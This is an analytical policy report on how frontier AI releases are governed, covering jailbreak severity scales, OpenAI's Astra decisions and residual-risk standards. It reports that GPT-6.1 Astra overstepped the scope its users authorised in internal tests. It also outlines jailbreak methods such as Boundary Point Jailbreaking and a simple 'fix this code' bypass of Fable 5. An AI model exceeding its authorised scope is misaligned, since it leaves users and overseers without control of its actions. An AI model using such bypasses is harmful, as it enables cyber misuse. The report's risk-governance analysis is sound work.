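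### GPT-6 Astra went out and GPT-6.1 Astra did not

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, the first of its models to receive that rating, and began rolling it out to selected customers two days later. By the end of the month, OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI could release Astra despite its Critical rating because the Preparedness Framework allows this if the model's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. One way to argue that they do is to show that the people with access are trustworthy, so OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic had separated Mythos 5 from Fable 5 in much the same way, and also relied on the public version's guardrails.

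OpenAI's treatment of Astra before release is harder to reconcile with its published framework. For Critical cyber capability, OpenAI had committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had also said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it explained that, as a precaution, it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Together, these statements suggest that OpenAI should have stopped developing Astra on 6 August and resumed only once it had specified those safeguards and controls.

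OpenAI did part of this. It paused a good deal of Astra work and tightened its requirements, but by 18 August it was allowing some Astra training and evaluations to continue because they met the new security standards. The company arguably kept its promise if those standards amounted to the Critical safeguards that the framework called for, but not if they were only interim measures. OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework, and it is unclear whether it had finished when it released the model on 3 September. A developer may have good reasons to revise its rules while deciding a case under them, particularly when the old rules did not anticipate the case, but doing so leaves outsiders without a fixed standard for judging the decision.

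In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release that needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI has not published the rate of these failures or the rate it would accept.

OpenAI may have reached opposite decisions because the two models posed different problems. With GPT-6 Astra, it was worried about misuse, and it could respond by choosing its users and filtering their requests. Vetting customers does little against a model that exceeds its instructions, since trustworthy customers would face the same danger. A filter might stop some unauthorised actions, but only those the company foresaw. On this reading, OpenAI was willing to release a model with very dangerous abilities if it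 could control who used them, but not a model it couldn't rely on to follow instructions.

That would be a defensible principle, and it would apply to returns as well as first releases. A flaw in access control might justify bringing a model back for vetted users first, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5, while a flaw in the model's own behaviour would justify keeping it from everyone. But OpenAI has not stated such a principle, and two decisions are too few to show that it follows one. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was also the easier decision in one respect, because customers had never had it and could keep using its predecessor.

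## Can a severity scale for jailbreaks settle when to act?

When Anthropic and the Commerce Department argued in June 2026 about the flaw in Fable 5, they had no shared way to describe its severity. Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, in early July, just after the model returned. The scale can help people sort findings and pinpoint disagreements. But it cannot settle when to withdraw a model or bring it back, because Anthropic didn't tie either action to any severity level. A finding's rating also depends heavily on one input, the same one that was in dispute in June.

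Some kind of grading is hard to avoid. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If he is right, every model in service can be jailbroken, so the existence of a jailbreak cannot by itself justify withdrawing a model. The proof does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find or how much harm they would do.

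Testers keep finding jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. It adds that, according to Fable 5's system card, the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges with that model within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic launched Fable 5 anyway, and GPT-5.5 was still available in June. Officials then acted on a different finding, though without a severity scale nobody could show that it was worse than the earlier ones.

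### Four scores and a total

Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain**, or uplift, is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
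- **Breadth** is how many distinct targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

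Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting language models. A jailbreak that produces many answers but few correct ones scores lower on capability gain because the attacker must already know enough about hacking to pick out the correct ones.

The scorer adds the four numbers and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

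The points are added unless capability gain is zero. In that case scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. This makes sense if the points are roughly logarithmic, as Anthropic suggests, because adding logarithms multiplies the underlying quantities, and a gain of zero stays zero no matter how often the jailbreak is used. A zero on any other axis does not stop the scoring, because a technique that works on only one vulnerability can still do great damage if that vulnerability is severe.

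Whoever makes the final judgement may set the level higher than the total indicates, but never lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it, without ruling out others: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known flaws.

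Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two of Anthropic's worked examples. The company rates a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and a harmless SQL injection (a standard way of attacking databases) taken from common tutorials as CJS-0. Those two are easy to rank without a scale. The harder test is whether independent scorers would agree about the cases in between.

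### Log4Shell at different dates

Three of Anthropic's examples concern Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of them, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model that month and it finds the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it at the time, so the attacker gains a great deal. In the third, a jailbroken present-day model does essentially the same thing, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is CJS-0.

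This is a sensible way to decide which report to deal with first. But if officials had tied Fable 5's return to a CJS level, the level could have dropped without any repair, because a competitor released a model that could do the same things. A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

The quality of competitors' safeguards may also affect the score. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research group FAR.AI, reports a test of four frontier models under identical attacks. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest. If a scorer counts a badly protected model as an available tool, jailbreaks of other models will score as less severe. Those scores may accurately reflect how much danger one more flawed model adds, but they could also let a whole industry rate its flaws as minor because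 they are common.

Discoverability also changes over time, but often in the opposite direction, as jailbreaks become easier to find. In February 2026 the British institute developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which needs only a model's visible responses. As CNAS explains it, the attacker takes a batch of harmful prompts that the model refuses and adds random distortion to the text until some get through. The attacker uses the share that gets through to refine the attack text, gradually reducing the distortion until the prompts read normally and still work. Methods like this can reduce months of specialist work to hours, so a jailbreak that was once hard to find may need a higher score later.

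### Fable 5 scored twice

The table applies the draft to the Amazon finding, first as Anthropic describes it and then assuming the technique gave attackers something new.

| Axis | No uplift, as Anthropic maintains | Real uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models produced the same results | At least 1, and perhaps 4 if attackers got abilities unique to Mythos |
| Breadth | No effect | Low if the technique unlocked one behaviour, high if it opened the full range of cyber tasks |
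| Ease of weaponization | No effect | Uncertain, because accounts of the effort involved differ |
| Discoverability | No effect | 0 or full marks, depending on which part of the rule the scorer applies |
| Level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, and possibly far above |

If capability gain scores zero, the finding is rated informational, even if the officials were right about everything else. If the score rises from 0 to 1, the total rises by more than one point, because the other three scores then count too. A slight disagreement about capability gain can therefore greatly change the severity rating.

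The evidence for a severity rating of zero is incomplete. In June, Anthropic announced a comparison with weaker models, but it supports a zero only for the outputs in Amazon's exercise. Rating the whole technique zero would require testing it on harder tasks and publishing the tests so that outsiders could repeat them.

A CJS-0 rating also would not mean that the safeguards had worked as intended. In the post that introduced the scale, Anthropic classed finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk. It classed developing exploits as high-risk and said it blocks their automatic generation. The exploit code in Amazon's report seems to belong in the second group, so the classifiers would be meant to block it even if it rated CJS-0 because it added nothing to what weaker models could write.

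Discoverability is also awkward to score because the same jailbreak can qualify for both full marks and 0 under Anthropic's draft. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* relays a report that the prompt was simply "fix this code". A technique that obvious is effectively public, which earns full marks, but a trusted reporter was keeping it confidential, which earns 0. Anthropic would need to say which condition takes priority, since confidentiality offers little protection when anyone could guess the prompt.

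It is also unclear whether officials could have used their judgement to raise a CJS-0. Anthropic wrote that scoring stops when the gain is zero, but also that judgement may raise the calculated level. One permitted reason, the lack of a quick fix, might have seemed to apply. Willison (2026) quotes Moussouris as arguing that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs. She was defending Anthropic, but a flaw that a developer cannot fix without damaging the product is arguably more serious on this scale. Anthropic then trained a classifier against the technique in less than three weeks, which weakens the argument for a higher level, although the extra false alarms support her point that a fix would make the model less useful.

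### What happened to CVSS

Anthropic cited the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as an example of an agreed standard. Security teams have used it for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The main difference is that a CJS score depends on what attackers can already do by other means, while CVSS, according to Resilient Cyber, measures theoretical severity in isolation. Software flaws are also easier to repair, because a patch can remove the faulty code, while a classifier trained against a jailbreak may still let some attempts through.

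CVSS scores began to affect how quickly organisations repaired flaws once organisations attached deadlines to them. A company might aim to repair a critical flaw within 14 days, according to Minimus' *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04*. The organisation's own policy or a regulator set the deadlines, and the score only determined which one applied.

Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. A severe flaw may be in a system that attackers cannot reach, while they are already exploiting a milder one elsewhere. A newer measure, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days, but it also leaves out how important the affected system is to its owner.

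The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) changed the rules for federal agencies on 10 June 2026, two days before the Fable 5 order. In its new directive, CISA (2026) requires them to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. CVSS plays no part in setting the deadlines. Agencies instead answer four questions, which Securin's *SSVC Just Got Teeth* lists:

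1. Can the public reach the affected system?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to exploit?
3. Can an attacker automate every step?
4. Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

If the answers all point to the highest risk, the agency has three days to make the repair and must also check whether attackers have already got in. Otherwise it has 14 days, 60 days or until the next system upgrade.

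A jailbreak rule could follow the same pattern by combining a severity score with facts about use. Resilient Cyber gives the example of a technique that works on both a customer-service chatbot and a model that can operate a company's production systems without supervision. The second case is far more dangerous, so a developer could restrict that kind of use and leave the chatbot running. The CJS draft has no axis for how a model is used, and the developer of a general-purpose model may not know what every customer has connected it to.

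CISA's approach also depends on agencies answering honestly. Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, welcomed the move away from CVSS but asked who would ensure that agencies assessed risk properly instead of ticking a box. The deadlines set only how quickly agencies must repair their systems, so they would not help an official decide whether a classifier that still fails occasionally is good enough for a withdrawn model to return.

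### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic's partners took the work further in November 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* found the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework until then.

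The forum's scorers rate capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, each from 0 to 3. They group these scores under severity and likelihood, then combine the results into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again matters most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. A zero means only that developers should handle the jailbreak through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings. The forum warns that it does not mean the jailbreak is harmless, a point that Anthropic's term "informational" might obscure.

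The new version is more specific about what earns a high or low score. A jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. It gets 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a lot of computing power, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware, this criterion measures the resources needed to find the technique, so an obvious prompt would no longer look hard to discover just because its reporter kept it quiet.

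The top score for capability gain is also easier to test. A jailbreak scores 3 if it makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. That is close to what officials told Fox Business about Fable 5, while Anthropic's account implies a 0. Testers could narrow this disagreement by giving the same hard tasks to a jailbroken Fable 5 and to the less restricted Mythos 5. If the jailbroken model performed far worse, the officials' claim would be hard to defend.

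### The developer as scorer

Critics worry that developers are writing the scale for their own products. Resilient Cyber compares this to the way some software vendors maintain their own vulnerability scores, and expects similar doubts about credibility. Techzine accepts that the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor at most, but describes Anthropic as trying to write a rulebook for the entire industry.

The worry is justified because so much depends on capability gain. Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models itself, so under its own scale it would have given its own flaw the lowest rating. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because it only stops a developer from playing down a high total, and a developer that scores capability gain at zero never gets one.

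A shared industry framework helps somewhat. OpenAI has no obvious reason to understate a flaw in Anthropic's model, and common definitions make a suspicious score easier to spot. But all the forum's members would benefit from lenient ratings, because each expects people to find jailbreaks in its own models.

Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing standards group, such as the security organisation OWASP, to take over the scale. OWASP already has a draft AI Vulnerability Scoring System, and its founding members include people from NIST, the NSA and Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's writer is also a founding member and admits to being biased. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* describes another existing system, which scores jailbreaks by severity, flexibility and real-world impact. A good reason to agree on a single scale is that a developer could otherwise choose whichever one made its flaw look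 least serious.

CNAS would give the assessment to CAISI and the NSA. They would reproduce a reported attack and its variants, test it on models across the industry and judge its severity. Trying variants would address the main weakness in the comparison that Anthropic described in June. But the administration was also a party to that dispute, so moving the scoring to government would not guarantee neutrality unless the agencies could explain their results in public.

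### Flaws and repairs outside the scale

The CJS scale covers only cyber misuse, so a jailbreak that unlocked help with a biological weapon would have no CJS level. Capability gain could also be used as a measure in biology, but testers would find it harder to establish what an attacker could already do, because they cannot safely run most of the experiments. The scale also doesn't cover a model that misbehaves without an attacker, as GPT-6.1 Astra did when it exceeded its users' instructions.

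CNAS's own proposal is broader, with four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks and diffusion roughly match Anthropic's capability gain and discoverability, but universality can span several domains, including biology. Depth, which has no direct counterpart in Anthropic's draft, separates a jailbreak that works for one exchange from one that keeps working through a long conversation or a long autonomous task. That difference mattered in the British institute's work on Fable 5, where testers needed hours to break the safeguards for single exchanges but days for longer tasks.

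The scale is also hard to use after a repair. If Fable 5 were scored again, the new classifier's high block rate could lower the score for ease of weaponization, because an attacker would need many attempts. The capability gain from a successful attempt might stay the same. It would fall to zero if, as Anthropic says, the answers that still get through are too vague to help an attacker. Even then, the low score would apply only to the known technique.

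### Levels without actions

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration and Anthropic discussed a joint method for assessing jailbreaks. *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, an article in the Ukrainian trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение that relayed Politico's reporting, said they wanted to classify how deeply a jailbreak had compromised the safeguards, which functions it exposed and what the practical consequences were, and to set conditions for government intervention. Anthropic later credited the government with feedback on its draft scale, but no sign has emerged that a US agency has adopted it, and the draft contains no conditions for intervention.

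CNAS comes closer to a rule for when to act. It wants the government to respond faster and more forcefully as the risk rises, and it lists possible steps: patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more widely, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off public access. It does not specify which assessment should lead to which step, or what evidence would allow officials to reverse a step.

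Anthropic's clearest commitment concerns the most severe jailbreaks. The example it gave in June was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The company promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity, but it did not promise to take the model offline.

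## How could acceptable residual risk be defined and measured?

Whoever returns a model to service has to judge how much harm the whole model is likely to do once people can use it again, and how much of that harm is acceptable. A severity scale is not enough for this because it rates one jailbreak at a time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "risk acceptance criteria" for rules that settle how much risk is acceptable and on what basis. The table lists six possible tests for a model's return. No government, developer or standards body appears to have published a numerical limit on the residual risk of a frontier model.

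| Standard | The model may return when | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected harm | Estimated harm per month or year is below a set amount | How many attacks to expect, how many get through, what attackers gain and what damage follows |
| No material uplift | It gives attackers little that models still available do not | The same dangerous tasks, run on this model and on the alternatives |
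| Required block rate | Safeguards stop a set share of attacks | Many recorded attempts using varied techniques |
| Hours of failed expert attack | Skilled testers have failed for a set time | Records of the testers' time, skill and access |
| Accepted safety case | A reviewer accepts a written argument that the model is safe enough | The argument, its evidence and a competent reviewer |
| Risk as low as reasonably practicable | Further safeguards would cost far more than they are worth | The cost and effect of each measure the developer could still take |

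### A limit on expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm that a forecaster predicts over a period, giving each possible event a weight equal to its probability. For misuse of a model, it is the product of four quantities:

residual risk = attempts × share that pass × chance that a passed output enables harm not otherwise possible × harm per event

Here, an attempt is a single request intended to do harm. The third quantity accounts for uplift, because an output the attacker could have got elsewhere adds no harm. All the figures below are invented for illustration.

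| Invented case | Attempts a month | Share that pass | Chance that a pass enables new harm | Harm per event | Expected harm a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some uplift | 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | $10 million | $1 million |
| Almost no uplift | 10,000 | 1% | 0.001% | $10 million | $10,000 |

In both cases, 100 attempts get past the safeguards each month. With some uplift, they lead to an average of 0.1 harmful events, at an expected cost of $1 million. With almost no uplift, they lead to an average of 0.001 events, at an expected cost of $10,000. A regulator with a limit of $100,000 a month would keep the first model offline and readmit the second, although their safeguards block the same share of attacks. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about Fable 5 mainly over the third quantity, but the only figure Anthropic published about the repair, a block rate of over 99%, concerns the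 second.

The Oxford AI governance group AIGI (2025) advocates sorting AI systems into tiers by the harm they might be expected to cause, each with specific safeguards. It argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will take. An official with such a limit would have to say which of the four quantities had changed between a model's withdrawal and its return, which Commerce Secretary Lutnick never had to do for Fable 5.

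If each of the four estimates in the $1 million case could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from $100 to $10 billion a month. The estimates must all describe the same attackers. Skilled attackers get through more often and can do more with what they obtain, so a developer that measures the pass rate among experts and the chance of harm among ordinary users will underestimate the risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain factors depend on one another, to move from verbal thresholds towards numerical ones.

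Average harm also doesn't show how bad the worst events could be. An average of $10 million per event could mean that every event costs $10 million, or that one in a thousand costs $10 billion and the rest cost nothing. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar distinction about accidents during AI training. He would accept some expected damage if the developer could pay for it and did, but considers potentially unbounded damage very different. A standard that limits average harm would therefore need a separate limit on the probability of the worst events.

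### From attackers' effort to expected harm

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Britain's AI Security Institute, set out a more detailed version of this calculation for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer must keep the harm its model adds below a threshold, T, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. The paper does not propose a value for T.

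In their model, an attempt is a whole project. A novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm and may send the AI model many requests along the way. The developer multiplies the number of attempts per year by the damage from a successful one and by the chance of success, and then subtracts the harm to expect if the model were not available. It estimates the chance of success in four steps:

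1. Experts judge how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time, both without the model and with a version that has no safeguards.
2. A red team, made up of people paid to attack the system safely, tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how long each answer takes them.
3. The developer adds that time to the novice's project. If 200 hours of work with an unrestricted model would give a 5% chance of success, and evading the safeguards takes another 300 hours, the novice reaches 5% only after 500 hours.
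4. Experts estimate how long would-be attackers persist, which shows how many would give up before then.

In this model, safeguards reduce risk by using up attackers' time, which a block rate does not measure. A classifier that stops 99% of attempts is a serious obstacle if each new attempt takes a day to prepare, but a weak one if a script can send a new variation every second.

The method lets developers connect test results with a decision, but Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, several of which come from expert surveys. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise says that red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk. The method also assumes a novice attacker, which limits the result. The regulation behind the Fable 5 order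 concerns foreign military intelligence services, which have far more than $30,000 and may not give up after a few hundred hours.

### Why a 99% block rate is not a risk level

If a safeguard has a 99% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69 and 63% after 100. Raising the block rate to 99.9% means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. A script could quickly send the 1,000 attempts needed to reach 63% if nothing stopped it.

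Account bans can stop an attacker from retrying until an attempt succeeds. Suppose each attempt has about a 1% chance of success and the developer closes any account after five blocked attempts. The attacker then has about a 5% chance per account and needs about 14 accounts for an even chance overall. Opening that many is easy if each takes only an email address, but hard if each requires a verified identity. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to test bans separately. During the main test, red-team members keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their results. Another team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts allow for illegal methods that the testers cannot use.

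If the classifier has a wide safety margin, it will repeatedly flag security workers doing ordinary work, and a strict ban would then exclude some of the people the developer most wants as users.

Real attempts are not independent, so 1 − 0.99ⁿ can overstate or understate the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds. Suppose that attackers make 100 attempts each, and that nine out of ten never get through while the tenth gets through on 10% of attempts. The overall block rate is still 99%, but only about 10% of attackers succeed, rather than the 63% expected if attempts were independent. The total number of harmful outputs is the same in both cases, but here they all go to the most capable group, so the expected harm could be higher even though fewer people succeed.

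Attackers also learn from refusals and from one another. If a tenth of the 10,000 monthly attempts in the earlier example used a shared prompt that worked nine times out of ten, the share of all attempts that passed would rise from 1% to 9.9%, and expected harm would rise from $1 million to $9.9 million a month. A developer could have correctly measured a 99% block rate the day before somebody posted that prompt.

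Measuring the block rate requires a large sample. If about 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true block rate is at least 99%. If even a few succeed, the tester needs many more attempts to reach the same confidence. Anthropic gave no sample size for its figure of over 99%, which covers one technique. In the formula, the share of attempts that succeed has to cover every technique that attackers are likely to try, including those they turn to once the old one stops working.

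### Hours of failed attack

A standard based on testers' time accounts for attackers who adapt, because good testers adapt too. Before launch, participants in Fable 5's public bug bounty spent an estimated 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find such jailbreaks at a constant rate, this result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with one discovery every 330 hours or so. At that rate, a hundred people of similar skill could find one in an afternoon. The bounty result is therefore less reassuring about a model with millions of users than about a lone attacker.

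The testers' skill matters even more than the number of hours they spend. According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours. A requirement of 1,000 hours of failed attempts would therefore mean little unless it specified who the testers were, what they were trying to obtain and what access they had.

Clymer and colleagues also want a developer to pay testers large sums for success and to hire people who own no shares in the company. Apart from routine patching, the developer should not train its safeguards on the testers' attacks, because the safeguards might then work only against those testers' methods. This is a particular danger after a withdrawal, when engineers have just trained a classifier against one known technique. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends keeping the red team separate from the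 people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots. It also recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because real attackers may put in much more effort.

### No material uplift over models still available

One standard would let a model return if attackers would gain little from it that they could not already get elsewhere. This is easier to apply than a limit on expected harm because it needs no estimate of how many attackers exist or how much damage they would do. Testers would give the same dangerous tasks to the jailbroken model and to the best available alternatives, and include the time spent on the jailbreak in the comparison.

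Developers already use similar tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company that assigns a model to its critical threshold only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios. The company defines its lower thresholds by the amount of uplift. For models below the critical threshold, it weighs risks against benefits when deciding how to release them.

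How much uplift counts as material is unclear. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but are not quantitative enough to enforce consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers also use different baselines, including human performance. A model may add little compared with a rival's latest release but a great deal compared with a person using a search engine, so a developer that can choose its baseline can often determine whether the uplift appears material.

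Small increases also accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive models makes attackers 5% more effective than the last. Each might pass as adding nothing material, but by the tenth, attackers would be 63% more effective than at the start. Measuring from a fixed date would prevent this, but it would also keep a model offline for providing help that attackers can already get from other models, which was Anthropic's complaint about the June order. A regulator could avoid part of this conflict by comparing a model with today's models when deciding whether one flaw justifies a withdrawal, and using a fixed baseline to decide how much risk the industry as a whole may add.

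### A safety case that a reviewer accepts

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. A safety case can combine the other standards. Its main claim might be that expected harm is below a limit, with block rates and testing hours as evidence.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the system cannot cause the harm at all. In a red-teamed case, the developer accepts that the system has dangerous abilities and argues that the safeguards keep people from using them. Fable 5 would need a red-teamed case, because it runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5. But Anthropic's defence in June was that the Amazon technique unlocked nothing new. That was closer to an inability argument, and it covered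 only that technique.

Clymer and colleagues build their example from three claims. The first is that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one identified path to harm. The second is that this risk remains below T as long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place while the model is in service. Each claim rests on smaller ones that a reviewer can challenge separately, such as whether the red team is more competent than the attackers it represents, or whether the model behaves the same in tests as in use.

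The paper also sets a deadline for repairs. The developer keeps testing after release and forecasts the risk a month ahead. If the forecast is heading above the limit, T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. The one-month deadline was chosen arbitrarily, but the paper checks it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With the paper's example figures, expected harm took three months to reach T because novices needed that long to make progress, so a developer that responded within a month would have stayed below the limit.

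The same reasoning suggests that a model may return when its forecast risk for the next month is below T, although Clymer and colleagues do not discuss a rule for return. This rule would also let many models stay in service during repairs. Anthropic trained its new classifier in less than three weeks, so under a one-month rule it might never have had to take Fable 5 offline. But keeping a model in service during repairs is safe only when harm develops slowly. Someone with working exploit code may need only days to cause harm, and the paper leaves such fast threats as an open question. Anyone defending the June order on these grounds would have to argue that the bypass could have led to serious attacks within a few days.

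A safety case can also seem complete when it isn't, because reviewers can check every claim in it and still miss a path to harm that the developer never considered. If T has no fixed value, a reviewer who accepts the case also has to decide privately how much risk is tolerable.

### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

In its guidelines on documenting safety before training runs, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds complexity that is hard to predict. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside or outside the company. They would therefore not govern the return of a public model.

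The approval process for training runs could still be adapted for decisions to return a model to service. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no such power over releases. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which might discourage careless arguments, but everyone involved would still be an OpenAI employee.

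thezvi's outline includes written dissents and a section on the completeness of the remaining risks. He thinks full adoption would be a great improvement, but he worries about relying on a list of risks and would not consider the result sufficient for a very advanced system. The press accounts include no figure for how much risk the managers may accept. In November OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced, so within two months it had gone somewhat beyond stating an aspiration.

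### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law often requires companies to reduce a risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". A company must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth. Suppose a withdrawn model would cause an expected $1 million of harm a month. If a better classifier would halve that harm for $100,000 a month, the developer has to install it before the model returns. If a further check would prevent only $10,000 of harm for $2 million, the developer may leave it out.

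This standard suits jailbreaks because it doesn't demand perfect safeguards, which Anthropic considers probably impossible. It also requires the developer to look for improvements beyond the reported flaw. For Fable 5, a reviewer could have asked whether closer monitoring, stricter bans or identity checks for security work would have reduced the risk with less disruption to legitimate users than a classifier that blocks more harmless code.

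The weakness of requiring only reasonable precautions is that it sets no upper limit on risk. A model could be extremely dangerous even after its developer had taken every reasonable precaution. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the British nuclear industry uses numerical bounds, including one above which a risk is unacceptable, and frontier AI has no equivalent. The developer also knows far more than any reviewer about what each safeguard would cost, so it could exaggerate those costs. Keeping the model offline is always a possible precaution, and whether it is reasonable depends on how much people lose without the model.

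### The costs of returning too early and too late

Suppose that keeping the model offline costs users and defenders $3 million a month. On the earlier figures, the model should return if it would cause $1 million of expected harm a month, and stay offline if a shared jailbreak has raised that to $9.9 million. The comparison is simple with these numbers, but the cost of a withdrawal is nearly as hard to estimate as the cost of misuse.

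While the model is offline, defenders lose its help and some software flaws stay open longer. Anthropic's argument about uplift applies to this loss too, because if weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, attackers gained little from it but defenders also lost little at that task when it was withdrawn. The company could still point to harder defensive work that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could do, but the abilities needed for that work would be just as valuable to an attacker who got past the safeguards.

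Withdrawing a model harms its developer and customers, while a cyberattack carried out with the model may harm people who never used it. A developer that decides alone will therefore tend to give misuse too little weight. An official may have the opposite bias, because the public would blame the official for an attack that used a model the government had just readmitted, but would hardly notice the vulnerabilities left unfixed while the model was withdrawn.

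An unnecessary withdrawal is also easier to correct than a premature return, because an agency can end a withdrawal the next day but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital. This supports caution where the possible harm is catastrophic. Returning the model to vetted defenders first, as the government did with Mythos 5, recovers some of the lost benefit while most potential attackers still have no access.

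A model can also return with safeguards so broad that honest users lose much of its value. Suppose people send 10 million coding requests a month, of which 10,000 are attacks, and a classifier blocks 99% of the attacks and 1% of everything else. It blocks 9,900 attacks and 99,900 harmless requests, so about ten of every eleven blocked requests are harmless, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time.

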